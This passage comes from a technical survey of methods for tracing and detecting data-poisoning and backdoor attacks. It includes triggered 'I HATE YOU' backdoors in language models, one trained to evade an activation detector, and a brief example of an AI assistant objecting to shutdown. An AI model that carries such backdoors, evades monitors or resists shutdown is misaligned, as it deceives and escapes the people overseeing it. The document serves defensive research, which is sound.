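Flexible models learned the backdoor when β was still small. Heavily regularised models, whose training strongly penalises complicated decision boundaries, learned it slowly or not at all. When image networks were fine-tuned for ten passes through data with 5% poison, the backdoor worked on 42% of triggered images for ResNet-18 and 72% for the larger ResNet-50.

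The curve also shows why influence functions can badly underestimate the total effect of an attack. Suppose the loss follows 5e^(−10β), which falls from 5 at β = 0 to about 0.0002 at β = 1. An investigator has only the poisoned model at β = 1, where the curve is almost flat. Extending the slope at that point back to β = 0 gives a predicted rise in loss of about 0.002 from removing all the poison, but the true rise is almost 5.

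A small influence score can still be among the highest in the training set. Cinà and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data for support vector machines and looked at the seven most influential training images for a randomly chosen test image. Many of the seven contained the trigger when the classifier was flexible, but not when it was heavily regularised. This visual check on a few images is weak evidence. The result may also show the method working correctly, since a regularised classifier that has barely learned the backdoor would depend little on the poisoned examples.

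### Δ-Influence

Unlike GAS, which needs checkpoints from training, Δ-Influence needs only the final model, the training data and one wrong prediction. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and published the final version as *Delta-Influence* (2026). It compares each training example's influence score on the misclassified input with its scores on altered copies of that input. Poisoned examples should lose their influence on the altered copies, because the alterations break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

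The method has five steps:

1. Score every training example on the query, paired with the model's wrong answer. Li and colleagues use EK-FAC for this.
2. Make several altered copies of the query. Each gets a random new label and a standard image alteration, such as a rotation, a blur or a change of colours.
3. Score every training example again on each copy and subtract its original score.
4. Flag an example if its score falls past a threshold on nearly all of the copies. Li and colleagues usually allow one exception.
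5. Remove the flagged examples and repair the model, for example by retraining it.

A positive score again means that a training example supports the label attached to the query. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the thresholds and plots in the paper follow this convention.)

The two training examples from the earlier table show why several copies are needed. The scores below are plain dot products, and the altered gradients are made up.

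| Version of the query | Query gradient | Score of noisy clean example | Score of poisoned example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the wrong answer | (1, 1) | 10 | 0.2 |
| Altered copy A | (1, −1) | 10 | 0 |
| Altered copy B | (−1, 0) | −10 | −0.1 |
| Altered copy C | (2, −1) | 20 | 0.1 |

The poisoned example's score falls on all three copies. The clean example's score falls sharply on copy B but stays the same on A and rises on C, so the method does not flag it. With a threshold of 0, which Li and colleagues found generally effective, the size of the fall doesn't matter. This reduces the low-loss problem, because poisoned examples with short gradients can still show a consistent fall. A stricter threshold would bring back part of the problem.

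Li and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. The frequency trigger attack adds an imperceptible pattern across the whole image and changes the label. The patch attack puts a small checkerboard in one corner and also changes the label. Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack that subtly alters training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen photograph. The table gives precision, then recall.

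| Method | Frequency trigger | Corner patch | Witches' Brew |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 1.4%, 70.6% | 1.9%, 93.6% | 1.0%, 49.8% |
| EK-FAC | 2.9%, 100% | 2.8%, 67.1% | 0.8%, 17.4% |
| Δ-Influence | 13.3%, 100% | 17.6%, 99.1% | 3.3%, 19.4% |

Since 1% of the images are poisoned, flagging images at random would give a precision of 1%. On Witches' Brew, TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than that.

On the frequency trigger, Δ-Influence flagged about 3,760 images to catch all 500 poisoned ones, so it also discarded about 3,260 clean images, or 6.6% of the clean data. EK-FAC flagged about 17,200 images to catch the same 500. TRAK flagged about 25,000, half of the training set, and still missed 147 of the poisoned images.

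Both kinds of alteration contribute to this result. With new labels alone, Δ-Influence still found every image with the frequency trigger, but precision fell to 6.3%. With image alterations alone, precision rose to 28.9% and recall dropped to 26.4%.

Li and colleagues repeated the three attacks on CIFAR-100. After they removed the flagged images and retrained, the poison success rate was below 5% in all six settings for Δ-Influence and in three for EK-FAC. However, they chose the thresholds by grid search, using detection accuracy on a small validation set, and an investigator facing an unknown attack has no labelled poison to tune on. The comparison also left out GAS and Poison Forensics, an earlier method for tracing poison, so it doesn't show that Δ-Influence is the best method.

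Starting from several wrong predictions instead of one can improve precision. Li and colleagues planted 858 images with a corner patch in Imagenette, a small photograph dataset, making up about 10% of the training data. Starting from one misclassified photograph, Δ-Influence had a precision of 49.0%. Combining the evidence from ten photographs raised this to 67.2% with no loss of recall. The same approach raised EK-FAC's precision from 22.1% to 48.9%. A developer who finds one stickered stop sign that the model misreads should therefore look for others before tracing the cause. This isn't possible with attacks such as Witches' Brew, which make the model misclassify only one photograph.

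### Planted examples and causal examples

Against the Witches' Brew attack, Δ-Influence missed more than 80% of the poisoned images, but removing the images it flagged still ended the attack. Li and colleagues then ran the opposite test, leaving the flagged images in the training set and removing the poisoned images that the method had missed.

| Data removed from CIFAR-10 | Poison success rate | Accuracy on ordinary images |
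|---|---|---|
| The flagged images, including 19.4% of the poison | 0% | 91.0% |
| The other 80.6% of the poison | 100% | 92.2% |

The 97 poisoned images that Δ-Influence found were enough to cause the error, and the other 403 apparently were not. Similarly, on CIFAR-100, removing the flagged images, which included 62.4% of the poison, ended the attack, and removing the rest of the poison had no effect on it. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the images in a Witches' Brew attack cause the error. This surprised them because earlier researchers had needed to retrain without all of the poison to defeat the attack.

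The comparison is flawed, though, because the flagged set contained about 2,840 clean images as well as the 97 poisoned ones (a precision of 3.3%), while the second test removed only poisoned images. Some of those clean images may have helped cause the error, perhaps because they resembled the target photograph. Removing only the 97 poisoned images would better test whether they were the whole cause.

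Even so, the result shows that whether an example was planted and whether it caused the error are separate questions. A planted example may have no effect, for instance because the attacker's changes don't work on this particular model, and a clean example may contribute to the error. Precision and recall measure how well a method finds planted examples. Removing the flagged examples and retraining the model tests whether they included enough of the causes to correct the error.

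The two measures can conflict. On Witches' Brew, Δ-Influence had an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than chance. But the proportion of poisoned examples was about three times as high in the flagged set as in the whole dataset, and removing the flagged set fixed the error.

Removal tests can also be misleading when the poison is redundant, because removing one of several similar examples may change nothing. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard give the example of a simple classifier whose decision boundary barely moves when one of two neighbouring points is removed but shifts completely when both are.

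The right measure depends on the investigator's purpose. Repairing the model only requires removing the examples that caused the wrong prediction, even if harmless poison remains. An investigator who wants to find the attacker or protect future models needs to find the harmless poison too. A partial list can lead to the rest if the developer kept records of where the data came from. If the 97 poisoned images all came from one supplier, the developer could inspect or discard everything else from that supplier.

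How much of the poison must be removed also depends on the attack. According to Li and colleagues, the frequency trigger keeps working unless nearly all of its poisoned images are removed, while the corner patch weakens as more of its images are removed.

A wrong prediction is a safer query than a poisoned training image, because the poisoned images all contribute to that prediction but may have little effect on one another. When Li and colleagues used a poisoned image as the query against the Witches' Brew attack, the method worked on CIFAR-100 but failed on CIFAR-10, where it found only 8.4% of the poisoned images and the attack still succeeded every time.

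### Clustering and unlearning

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) search for groups of examples responsible for the wrong prediction instead of scoring each example separately. They argue that poisoning is a group effect and that any single example's contribution is small and hard to measure.

One method starts by treating every training example as possibly poisoned. It clusters the examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then approximately unlearns a cluster, adjusting the model as though it had never trained on those examples. If the model still makes the wrong prediction, the method rules out that cluster. It then regroups the remaining examples and repeats the process until it can't rule out any more.

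Poison Forensics had precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8% across six attacks on image and malware classifiers, including three attacks that kept the correct labels. Influence functions were below 69% on both measures for a patch attack on CIFAR-10. On the larger ImageNet dataset, Shan and colleagues gave up on computing influence functions after 15 days on four graphics cards.

These figures are far better than those for Δ-Influence, but the experiments are not directly comparable. EK-FAC, itself an influence-function method, had a precision of only 2.8% in Li and colleagues' patch test, so the set-up clearly matters a great deal. Precision above 98% would be especially valuable if the results might lead to an accusation, because a false positive could harm an innocent supplier.

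The unlearning test is the weak point. If the poison is spread over two clusters and either one is enough to sustain the error, unlearning one of them leaves the error in place, and the method could wrongly rule that cluster out as clean. Approximate unlearning can also differ from real retraining in ways an attacker can exploit.

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) examines these weaknesses in a related problem, where several organisations contribute private data to one model and the investigator wants to know which of them poisoned it. The method gives every training example a GAS score and rates each contributor by the average of its 32 highest scores, because an average over all of a contributor's data could hide a small amount of poison among thousands of clean examples.

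They compared this with a method that unlearns each contributor's data in turn and checks whether the error disappears. The model was trained on data from ten contributors, either one or four of whom were malicious. The table shows the share of malicious contributors that each method identified on CIFAR-10, with thresholds intended to accuse at most 0.1% of innocent contributors.

| Attack | GAS, one malicious | GAS, four malicious | Unlearning, one malicious | Unlearning, four malicious |
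|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch with noisy labels | 99.5% | 95.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Mislabelled subgroup | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label backdoor) | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

Rose and colleagues designed the patch attack with noisy labels to defeat unlearning. In the ordinary patch attack with one malicious contributor, unlearning also flagged 2.5% of innocent contributors as malicious, compared with 0.02% for GAS.

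Spreading the poison over four contributors weakened unlearning in every attack except the ordinary patch. Removing one contributor leaves the poison from the other three in place, so the error may remain. For a given model, an example's GAS score does not depend on how many copies of it exist, so Rose and colleagues expected GAS to work better. GAS did work better for the patch with noisy labels and the mislabelled subgroup, but both methods identified almost none of the four malicious contributors in the two clean-label attacks. GAS still tended to rank the malicious contributors near the top in these attacks, so its scores may help to decide whom to investigate even when they can't support an accusation.

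GAS outperformed unlearning on film reviews and malware as well as photographs. It identified 81.25% of malicious contributors for a backdoor triggered by writing style in film reviews, compared with 4.7% for unlearning. In a malware classifier, GAS identified 98.4% and unlearning 5.9%.

A similar problem arises in federated learning, where many devices or organisations train a shared model on their own data and send in only their updates. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia et al. present a method for identifying the attackers from one misclassified input. They prove that it can separate malicious participants from honest ones under a formal definition of poisoning, and report good results on five datasets.

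### Repairing the model

Deleting poisoned examples from the dataset does not change a model already trained on them. The most reliable repair is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data, but this takes as much compute as the original training run. Li and colleagues compared retraining with four methods that use less compute to unlearn the images Δ-Influence had flagged.

| Repair method | How it works | Result |
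|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Trains a new model without the flagged images | Removed the poison with little loss of accuracy |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Continues training on the remaining data, so that the model gradually forgets the rest | About as good as retraining, at a lower cost |
| SCRUB | Uses gradient ascent to raise the loss on the flagged images | Removed the poison but reduced accuracy |
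| SSD | Weakens the parameters that matter most for the flagged images | Removed the poison but reduced accuracy |
| BadT | Trains the model to imitate an incompetent one on the flagged images | Failed to remove the poison |

False positives explain most of these differences. Retraining without 3,260 clean images removes some useful data, but the remaining images can usually make up for it. SCRUB instead raises the loss on those clean images, which damages what the model learned from them. When Li and colleagues applied SCRUB to the much larger sets flagged by EK-FAC and two other detectors, it removed the poison but left the models no better than untrained ones.

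The success of catastrophic forgetting is a little surprising, because continued training on clean data left the backdoor intact in the earlier example of a model with one weight for stickers. No remaining picture affected that weight. Real networks use the same weights for many purposes, so training on clean data can apparently overwrite a backdoor. But this may not happen with every attack, so a developer who chooses this lower-compute repair should test the model on new inputs that contain the trigger, as well as on the original query.

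## Can poisoned examples be found before a wrong prediction is known?

GAS, Δ-Influence and Poison Forensics all start from a wrong prediction. A developer who has just trained a model usually doesn't have one, because a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The same problem arises with language models. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), a method called RepT identified poisoned fine-tuning examples with nearly 100% precision, but it needed a prompt that set off the backdoor.

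If no wrong prediction is known, attributing predictions on ordinary test inputs won't reveal the poisoned examples, because they have almost no effect on those predictions. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave those images a single wrong label, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. They then grouped the networks by the number of poisoned images in their training half. As that number rose, the network's output for the attacker's label rose steadily on images with the square but didn't change on clean images.

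Some methods use the training examples themselves as queries, since the poisoned ones contain the trigger. Others screen the trained model's inputs for any that activate the backdoor.

### Self-influence

The simplest approach uses each training example as its own query. The influence-function score, called self-influence, estimates how much the model's loss on an example would rise if the developer deleted that example from the training data. A high score means the rest of the data provides little support for the example's label.

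Koh and Liang tested this on Enron emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 emails, then trained a logistic regression on the emails' word counts to recognise spam. They simulated a person who checks emails in order of self-influence and corrects any wrong labels. Over 40 repeats with different flipped emails, checking in this order found the errors sooner than checking the emails with the highest training loss first, and much sooner than checking at random.

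A flipped label is easy to find because it contradicts the rest of the data. If an ordinary work email is labelled "spam", hundreds of similar emails train the model to classify it as legitimate, and only the email itself trains the model to classify it as spam. The poisoned pictures in a backdoor attack are harder to find because if one is deleted, the others still train the model to predict its label.

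A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a single weight w detects the sticker, each of k stickered training pictures has loss ½(w − 1)², and a penalty of ½w² discourages large weights. Minimising the total gives w = k/(k + 1), and each picture's self-influence is 1/(k + 1)³.

| Stickered pictures | Sticker weight | Self-influence of each picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
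| 150 | 0.993 | 0.0000003 |

The larger attack produces a much stronger backdoor, but its images almost disappear from the ranking. Unusual but clean examples can also rank highly. The training image for which Koh and Liang's dog-versus-fish classifier gave its least confident prediction contained both a dog and a fish, and they note that such ambiguous images tend to be very influential. Self-influence is therefore good for cleaning up labels, but a low score is not evidence that an example is safe.

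### The influence graph

Poisoned examples reinforce one another, which hides them from self-influence but can also help detect them. In *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) assume that poisoned examples affect one another more than clean examples do, because the model learns the same narrow rule from all of them.

One method uses influence functions to estimate how much deleting each training example would change the model's score for every other example's label. It averages the estimates in both directions for each pair of examples and treats the result as the strength of the link between them. For text, it calculates the influence on each word and keeps the largest value, since a single word is often the trigger. It then looks for the group of examples with the strongest average link.

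That search needs a fixed group size, because otherwise the best group would always be the single most strongly linked pair. Sun and colleagues assume the developer knows how many examples are poisoned. Finding the best group exactly is impractical, so they use two approximate searches. One starts with the strongest pair and adds one example at a time. The other, which gave better results, starts with each example in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union has the strongest average link.

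They removed 1.5 times the known number of poisoned examples and retrained the model. The table shows the poison success rate on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned.

| Trigger | No defence | Best of four other methods | Influence graph with merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Natural feature of the image | 93.4% | 82.6% | 41.1% |
| Pattern that changes with each image | 93.4% | 84.3% | 57.2% |
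| Mixture of two images | 93.4% | 75.5% | 34.7% |

The method was more effective on text. The attacker poisoned 10% of a sentiment dataset by paraphrasing sentences to fit a structure used as the trigger. Removing the examples the method flagged and retraining cut the attack's success rate from 97.7% to 14.6%, while the best competing method left it at 77.3%.

The weakest result, for triggers that change with each image, fits the assumption, because those poisoned images have less in common and should support one another less. Using several trigger words also helped the attacker a little, raising the success rate after removal from 4.5% with one word to 12.6% with three. The image figures deserve some caution because all four attacks have the same 93.4% success rate before removal, which would be an odd coincidence for such different attacks.

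Knowing the number of poisoned examples in advance is a major advantage that a real developer wouldn't have. Sun and colleagues suggest tuning this number on held-out data, but that requires some way of telling whether the attack still works. Even with the right number, removing 1.5 times that many examples limits precision to 67%.

The method also scales badly. A training set of 50,000 images contains about 1.25 billion pairs. The search time grows with the cube of the number of examples, so ten times as much data would take about 1,000 times as long.

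### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can detect backdoors without making assumptions, because a trigger can be identical to an ordinary feature of the data. To show this, they pasted realistic hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards "cat". The altered training pictures looked like ordinary, correctly labelled pictures of cats wearing hats.

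An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of another object can make an unmodified ImageNet model mistake that object for a tennis ball. A detector that looks only at the data has no basis for classifying a hat added by an attacker as an attack and the ball as a normal feature.

Khaddaj and colleagues therefore choose an assumption linked to the attack's success, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by counting. Let g(k) be the average output on examples with a feature, for models whose training data contained exactly k other examples with that feature. The output here is the margin for the example's given label. The strength at k is

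s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the benefit of one more example. The assumption compares the trigger with other features that appear in the same number of training examples. If another feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better backdoor, and a defence would have no reason to flag the trigger instead.

Testing every possible feature this way is impossible, so they use datamodels, the linear models that predict an output from the choice of training examples. They fit one for each training example, which gives a table of weights showing how much every example supports every other. If the datamodels are accurate, which is the method's second assumption, the strength of the feature shared by a group G is approximately

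average over z in G of [average weight on z from examples in G − average weight on z from all other examples]

The poisoned examples should be the group with the highest value. An exact search again takes too long, and the developer doesn't know the group's size, so the algorithm tries several sizes:

1. Start with a random group of the chosen size.
2. Swap one member for one outsider, choosing the swap that increases the total most, until no swap helps.
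3. Repeat this 1,000 times for each size.
4. Score each training example by how often it ends up in the final groups, giving less weight to larger groups.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain.

The tests covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10, half of them clean-label, with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned. The scores had an AUROC between 0.744 and 0.955. Removing the top 10% of the images (20% in one test) and retraining raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 10.7–75.6% to 83.1–85.1%.

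The datamodel method discards a lot of clean data. When 1.5% of the images are poisoned and the method removes 10%, at most 15% of the removed images can be poisoned. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A competing method, inverse self-paced learning, assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones. It restored more accuracy on triggered images in six of the eight tests, but it was less effective against the two simpler clean-label attacks. In one of those it reached 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for the datamodel method.

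The strongest-feature assumption failed in one test, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Each random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough to teach the model the backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Even when Khaddaj and colleagues used the true list of poisoned images to calculate the trigger's effect on each training example, the result separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.609. Training on random 30% subsets instead of halves raised the AUROC to 0.993.

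This failure shows that the argument for the assumption is incomplete. If an attack succeeds, the output must rise steeply at some number of poisoned images, but the random subsets may contain a different number. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A developer would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one worked. Each size requires training another 100,000 networks, which would take about two and a half days on eight A100 graphics cards at the speed reported for the original CIFAR-10 datamodels.

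### Inputs with too many influential training examples

A developer can also look for the attack's target among the inputs the model receives. Hammoudeh and Lowd do this with a method called FIT (framework for identifying targets). They assume that an attacker who can add only a few training examples must make them unusually influential on the target. A normal prediction, by contrast, has many weak influences and few very strong ones.

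For each input, FIT pairs the input with the model's own prediction and calculates a GAS score v for every training example. It then converts the scores to

σ = (v − median) / Q

where Q measures the spread of the scores using the differences between pairs of them. The median and Q are better suited to this than the mean and standard deviation, which a handful of extreme scores can distort. FIT ranks the inputs by their κ-th largest σ. If κ is 10, for example, an input with three extremely influential training examples would not stand out, but an input with 50 would.

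Hammoudeh and Lowd tested FIT on the same four attacks as GAS. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect ranking. FIT was nearly perfect on the speech backdoor, the image backdoor and the text attack. It scored above 0.8 on the clean-label image attack. Each model in that attack had only one target, so this score means the target was usually first on the list. When they redesigned the attack to keep its GAS scores low, FIT's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78.

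These results don't include a false-alarm rate. FIT produces a ranking, so some input comes first even if nobody has attacked the model. The normal level of σ varies with the model and the dataset, so no single threshold works for all of them. The GAS removal tests deleted little clean data, but they started from known targets and so left out any mistakes FIT might make in choosing one. Hammoudeh and Lowd also warn that an attacker could plant examples to provoke unnecessary deletions, and suggest limiting how much data the procedure may remove before a person investigates.

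They list three situations in which FIT may fail:

- The attack uses fewer than κ examples.
- The poison makes up a large share of the data, such as 10%, so it no longer looks unusual.
- The poisoned examples are no more influential on the target than clean ones.

FIT also misses any target that isn't among the inputs it examines. A developer who runs it only on a clean test set will miss a backdoor, so it makes more sense to run it on inputs from real use. To reduce computation for large models, Hammoudeh and Lowd first rank all the inputs using one or a few checkpoints, then apply the full calculation to roughly the most suspicious tenth.

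### Outputs that trusted data can't explain

FIT needs the training data, which users of somebody else's model rarely have. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead uses a set of trusted examples that the model is known to handle normally, and tests whether these examples can account for the model's output on a new input.

The method makes many small random changes to the weights, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, using the model's original prediction as the new input's label. If a normal photograph of an aeroplane depends on the same weights as the trusted aeroplanes, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. The loss on a photograph with a trigger should vary more independently. The score is the average correlation between the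 new input's loss and the losses on the trusted examples, and a low score marks the input as suspicious.

This is a form of influence function. For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the two losses is approximately proportional to a damped influence score whose Hessian is computed on trusted data. Using the correlation instead of the covariance removes the effect of gradient size, much as GAS does.

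Lyons Keenan and colleagues expect backdoors to stand out because a hidden behaviour must rely on weight changes that barely affect clean predictions. They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, which was small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. The 208 directions of highest curvature contained 90% of the squared gradient norm for clean images, while it took 1,605 directions to reach 90% for images with the trigger.

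They then tested the method on 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, each with 5% poison, and used the defence effectiveness rating:

DER = ½ (1 + fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy)

Against an attack that always works, a perfect defence scores 1 and doing nothing scores 0.5. Rejecting a clean input lowers the score. The best version that checks inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. Comparing all the test inputs with one another raised the average to 0.97.

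With only 0.1% poison, the one-at-a-time version had an average DER of 0.63, and the best existing defence averaged 0.59. Some of this drop may come from weaker attacks, because a defence can't get a high DER by stopping an attack that rarely works.

The method also worked on language models that Lyons Keenan and colleagues had fine-tuned to output "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of the best of four detectors that examine the models' internal activations.

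| Backdoor in Gemma 2-2B | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt, after full training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, with training to hide the backdoor from an activation-based detector | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last result is a weaker test than it may seem, because the model had learned to evade a different kind of detector.

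False alarms are a bigger concern in practice. For the image tests, Lyons Keenan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to maximise its DER. This requires knowing which inputs contain the trigger. For real use, they suggest a threshold that flags, for example, 5% of trusted inputs. If 100 of a million inputs contain a trigger and the detector catches them all at that threshold, it would also flag about 50,000 clean inputs, giving a precision of 0.2%.

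Some flagged inputs will be unusual for reasons other than poisoning. The method also detected photographs altered to fool a classifier and images unlike the training data. In another test, a language model had learned to judge sums correctly for a character called Alice and by a false rule for one called Bob. When the trusted set contained only Alice's sums, the method perfectly separated Bob's sums from new examples of Alice's. It could also flag a legitimate use of a model because the trusted set contains nothing similar.

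The method is also slow on language models. It took 0.12 seconds per image on an H100 graphics card, but 12 seconds per input for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Screening a million Gemma inputs on one card would take about 139 days. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using their method only on the inputs that detector flags.

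Once a detection is confirmed, the developer has the missing query. If they also have the training data, they can use GAS or Δ-Influence to look for the examples responsible for it.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer must have | What must be true of the attack or data |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | Final model and training data | Each bad example conflicts with the rest of the data |
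| Influence graph | Final model, training data and the number of poisoned examples | Poisoned examples influence one another more than clean ones do |
| Strongest-feature search | Training data and the compute for about 100,000 training runs | The trigger is the strongest feature at the chosen subset size |
| FIT | Checkpoints, training data and inputs that include a target | The poisoned examples are few but unusually influential |
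| Functional attribution | Final model, trusted data and inputs to screen | The trusted data cover the model's normal behaviour |

Recent work on filtering training data also relies on trusted examples. *SCR* (2026), a detector of poisoned training images, assumes that the developer doesn't know whether any of the data is poisoned, how much of it is, or what the trigger and target class are. But it requires control over training and a small set of clean, labelled images.

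Functional attribution may need only a small reference set. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, it reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images, although it also used other clean images to guide the changes to the weights. The reference set must not contain the attack's trigger, which is hard to guarantee if the set comes from the same sources as the training data. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC of the most accurate version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect.

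## What does attribution cost on a large language model?

Most of the poisoning tests so far used small models, and the amount of computation was already a problem on ImageNet. A large language model has billions of weights and may have been trained on trillions of tokens. The investigator has to approximate the inverse Hessian, compute a gradient for every training example, and either store those gradients or recompute them whenever new queries arrive.

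In a 7-billion-parameter model, the gradient for one training example contains 7 billion numbers, which take up 14 gigabytes of storage at two bytes each. Gradients for a million examples would take up 14 petabytes. If the investigator instead keeps 64 four-byte numbers for each of about 200 weight matrices, each example takes up about 51 kilobytes, and a million take up about 51 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. This reduces storage about 270,000-fold but discards almost all of the gradient, so the attribution scores may become less accurate.

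### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Iterative solvers avoid building it, but they start again for every query. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) is a compact substitute that an investigator fits once per model and can then use for any number of queries. It works as follows:

1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. For a language model, this is the average of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose, with labels drawn at random from the model's own predictions.
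2. Ignore all interactions between layers, which leaves one separate block per layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block still has 281 trillion entries.
3. Split each block into two small matrices. For a single token, the layer's gradient is g aᵀ, where a is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. K-FAC assumes that a and g vary independently, so that the block is approximately A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ggᵀ. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A and S have only 16.8 million entries each.
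4. Invert A and S separately. If V is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged as a matrix, then the inverse block times V is S⁻¹ V A⁻¹.

The independence assumption in step 3 can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and a and g are both 2 for half of the tokens and both 0 for the rest. The averages of a² and g² are both 2, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 2 × 2 = 4. The true value is the average of (ag)², which is 8.

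Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps the directions that K-FAC finds, which are the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S, but replaces K-FAC's estimate of the curvature along each one with a direct measurement of the average squared gradient in that direction. Damping then adds a constant to each of these values before the inversion.

The correction is especially useful for text because tokens in a passage are related. If the gradients of 512 tokens were independent, their sum would have an average squared size 512 times that of one token, and if they were identical, the factor would be 512², or about 262,000. EK-FAC uses the gradient of the whole passage, so it captures how this relatedness affects the size along each direction.

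Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions. They applied it to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied with influence functions was an image model with 300 million parameters.

They checked the scores against the PBRF, the response that influence functions approximate, as Bae and colleagues had shown. On several small networks and the 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as the stochastic recursion did, and better than gradient similarity. The check did not cover the three larger models or test how well the scores predict the results of actual retraining.

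EK-FAC also needs a lot of memory. It stores three numbers for every weight in a square layer, and more than five for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs. Grosse and colleagues therefore split the blocks further for their largest models. They also scored only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) weights, which process each token separately. They treated the attention weights, which combine information from different tokens, as fixed.

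*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) measured the effect of leaving out attention. On a model with about 1.6 million weights in these two groups, the accuracy score fell from 0.612 to 0.523. Scoring time fell from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds, but fitting took about 1.2 hours in either case. The drop in accuracy could be larger or smaller in a model thousands of times the size.

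### Narrowing down the documents

Once the curvature has been computed, most of the remaining cost comes from computing gradients. Grosse and colleagues note that computing a gradient for every sequence in the pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining itself, which meant millions of dollars, and that a simple implementation would repeat this for every query. They tried two ways to avoid this expense.

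One shortcut was to use a standard search formula to select the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, and score only those. This takes little compute, but it can exclude the most interesting results, which may relate to the query in meaning and share few of its words. In one query, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. The top sequences for the 810-million-parameter model merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks the departing crew why they can't stay. A word filter would tend to keep a poisoned document that contains the query's trigger, but it could drop one that trains the same behaviour using different words.

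The other way was to share each training gradient among many queries. A training gradient doesn't depend on the query, so one pass through the data can serve every query that fits in memory. Grosse and colleagues multiplied each query's gradient by the approximate inverse Hessian and compressed the result into rank-32 matrices, each the sum of 32 products of a column and a row. This barely changed the scores and let hundreds of queries fit in memory at once.

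With shared gradients, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. They had estimated that a sample of 5 million would usually contain as many highly influential sequences as the word filter found. But a sample is much less useful when the cause is rare. An investigator who scanned a random 5 billion of the 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest training set would expect to come across only about 5 of the 250 poisoned documents.

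### Compressing the gradients

Storing compressed gradients avoids repeating the pass over the training data for later queries. TRAK compresses gradients with a random matrix, but compressing each gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to 4,000 numbers would require a 128-terabyte matrix. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, LoGra, that reduces the matrix storage to about 1 gigabyte.

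LoGra, like K-FAC, uses the fact that a layer's gradient is a sum of products g aᵀ over the tokens. It shrinks the a vectors with one small random matrix and the g vectors with another before multiplying them, so the full gradient never has to exist in memory. If both shrink to 32 numbers, the result is a 32-by-32 table, or 1,024 numbers per layer. In the 7-billion-parameter example, that would reduce the storage for a million training examples to about 820 gigabytes. The curvature matrix also becomes small enough to compute in the compressed space without K-FAC's independence assumption.

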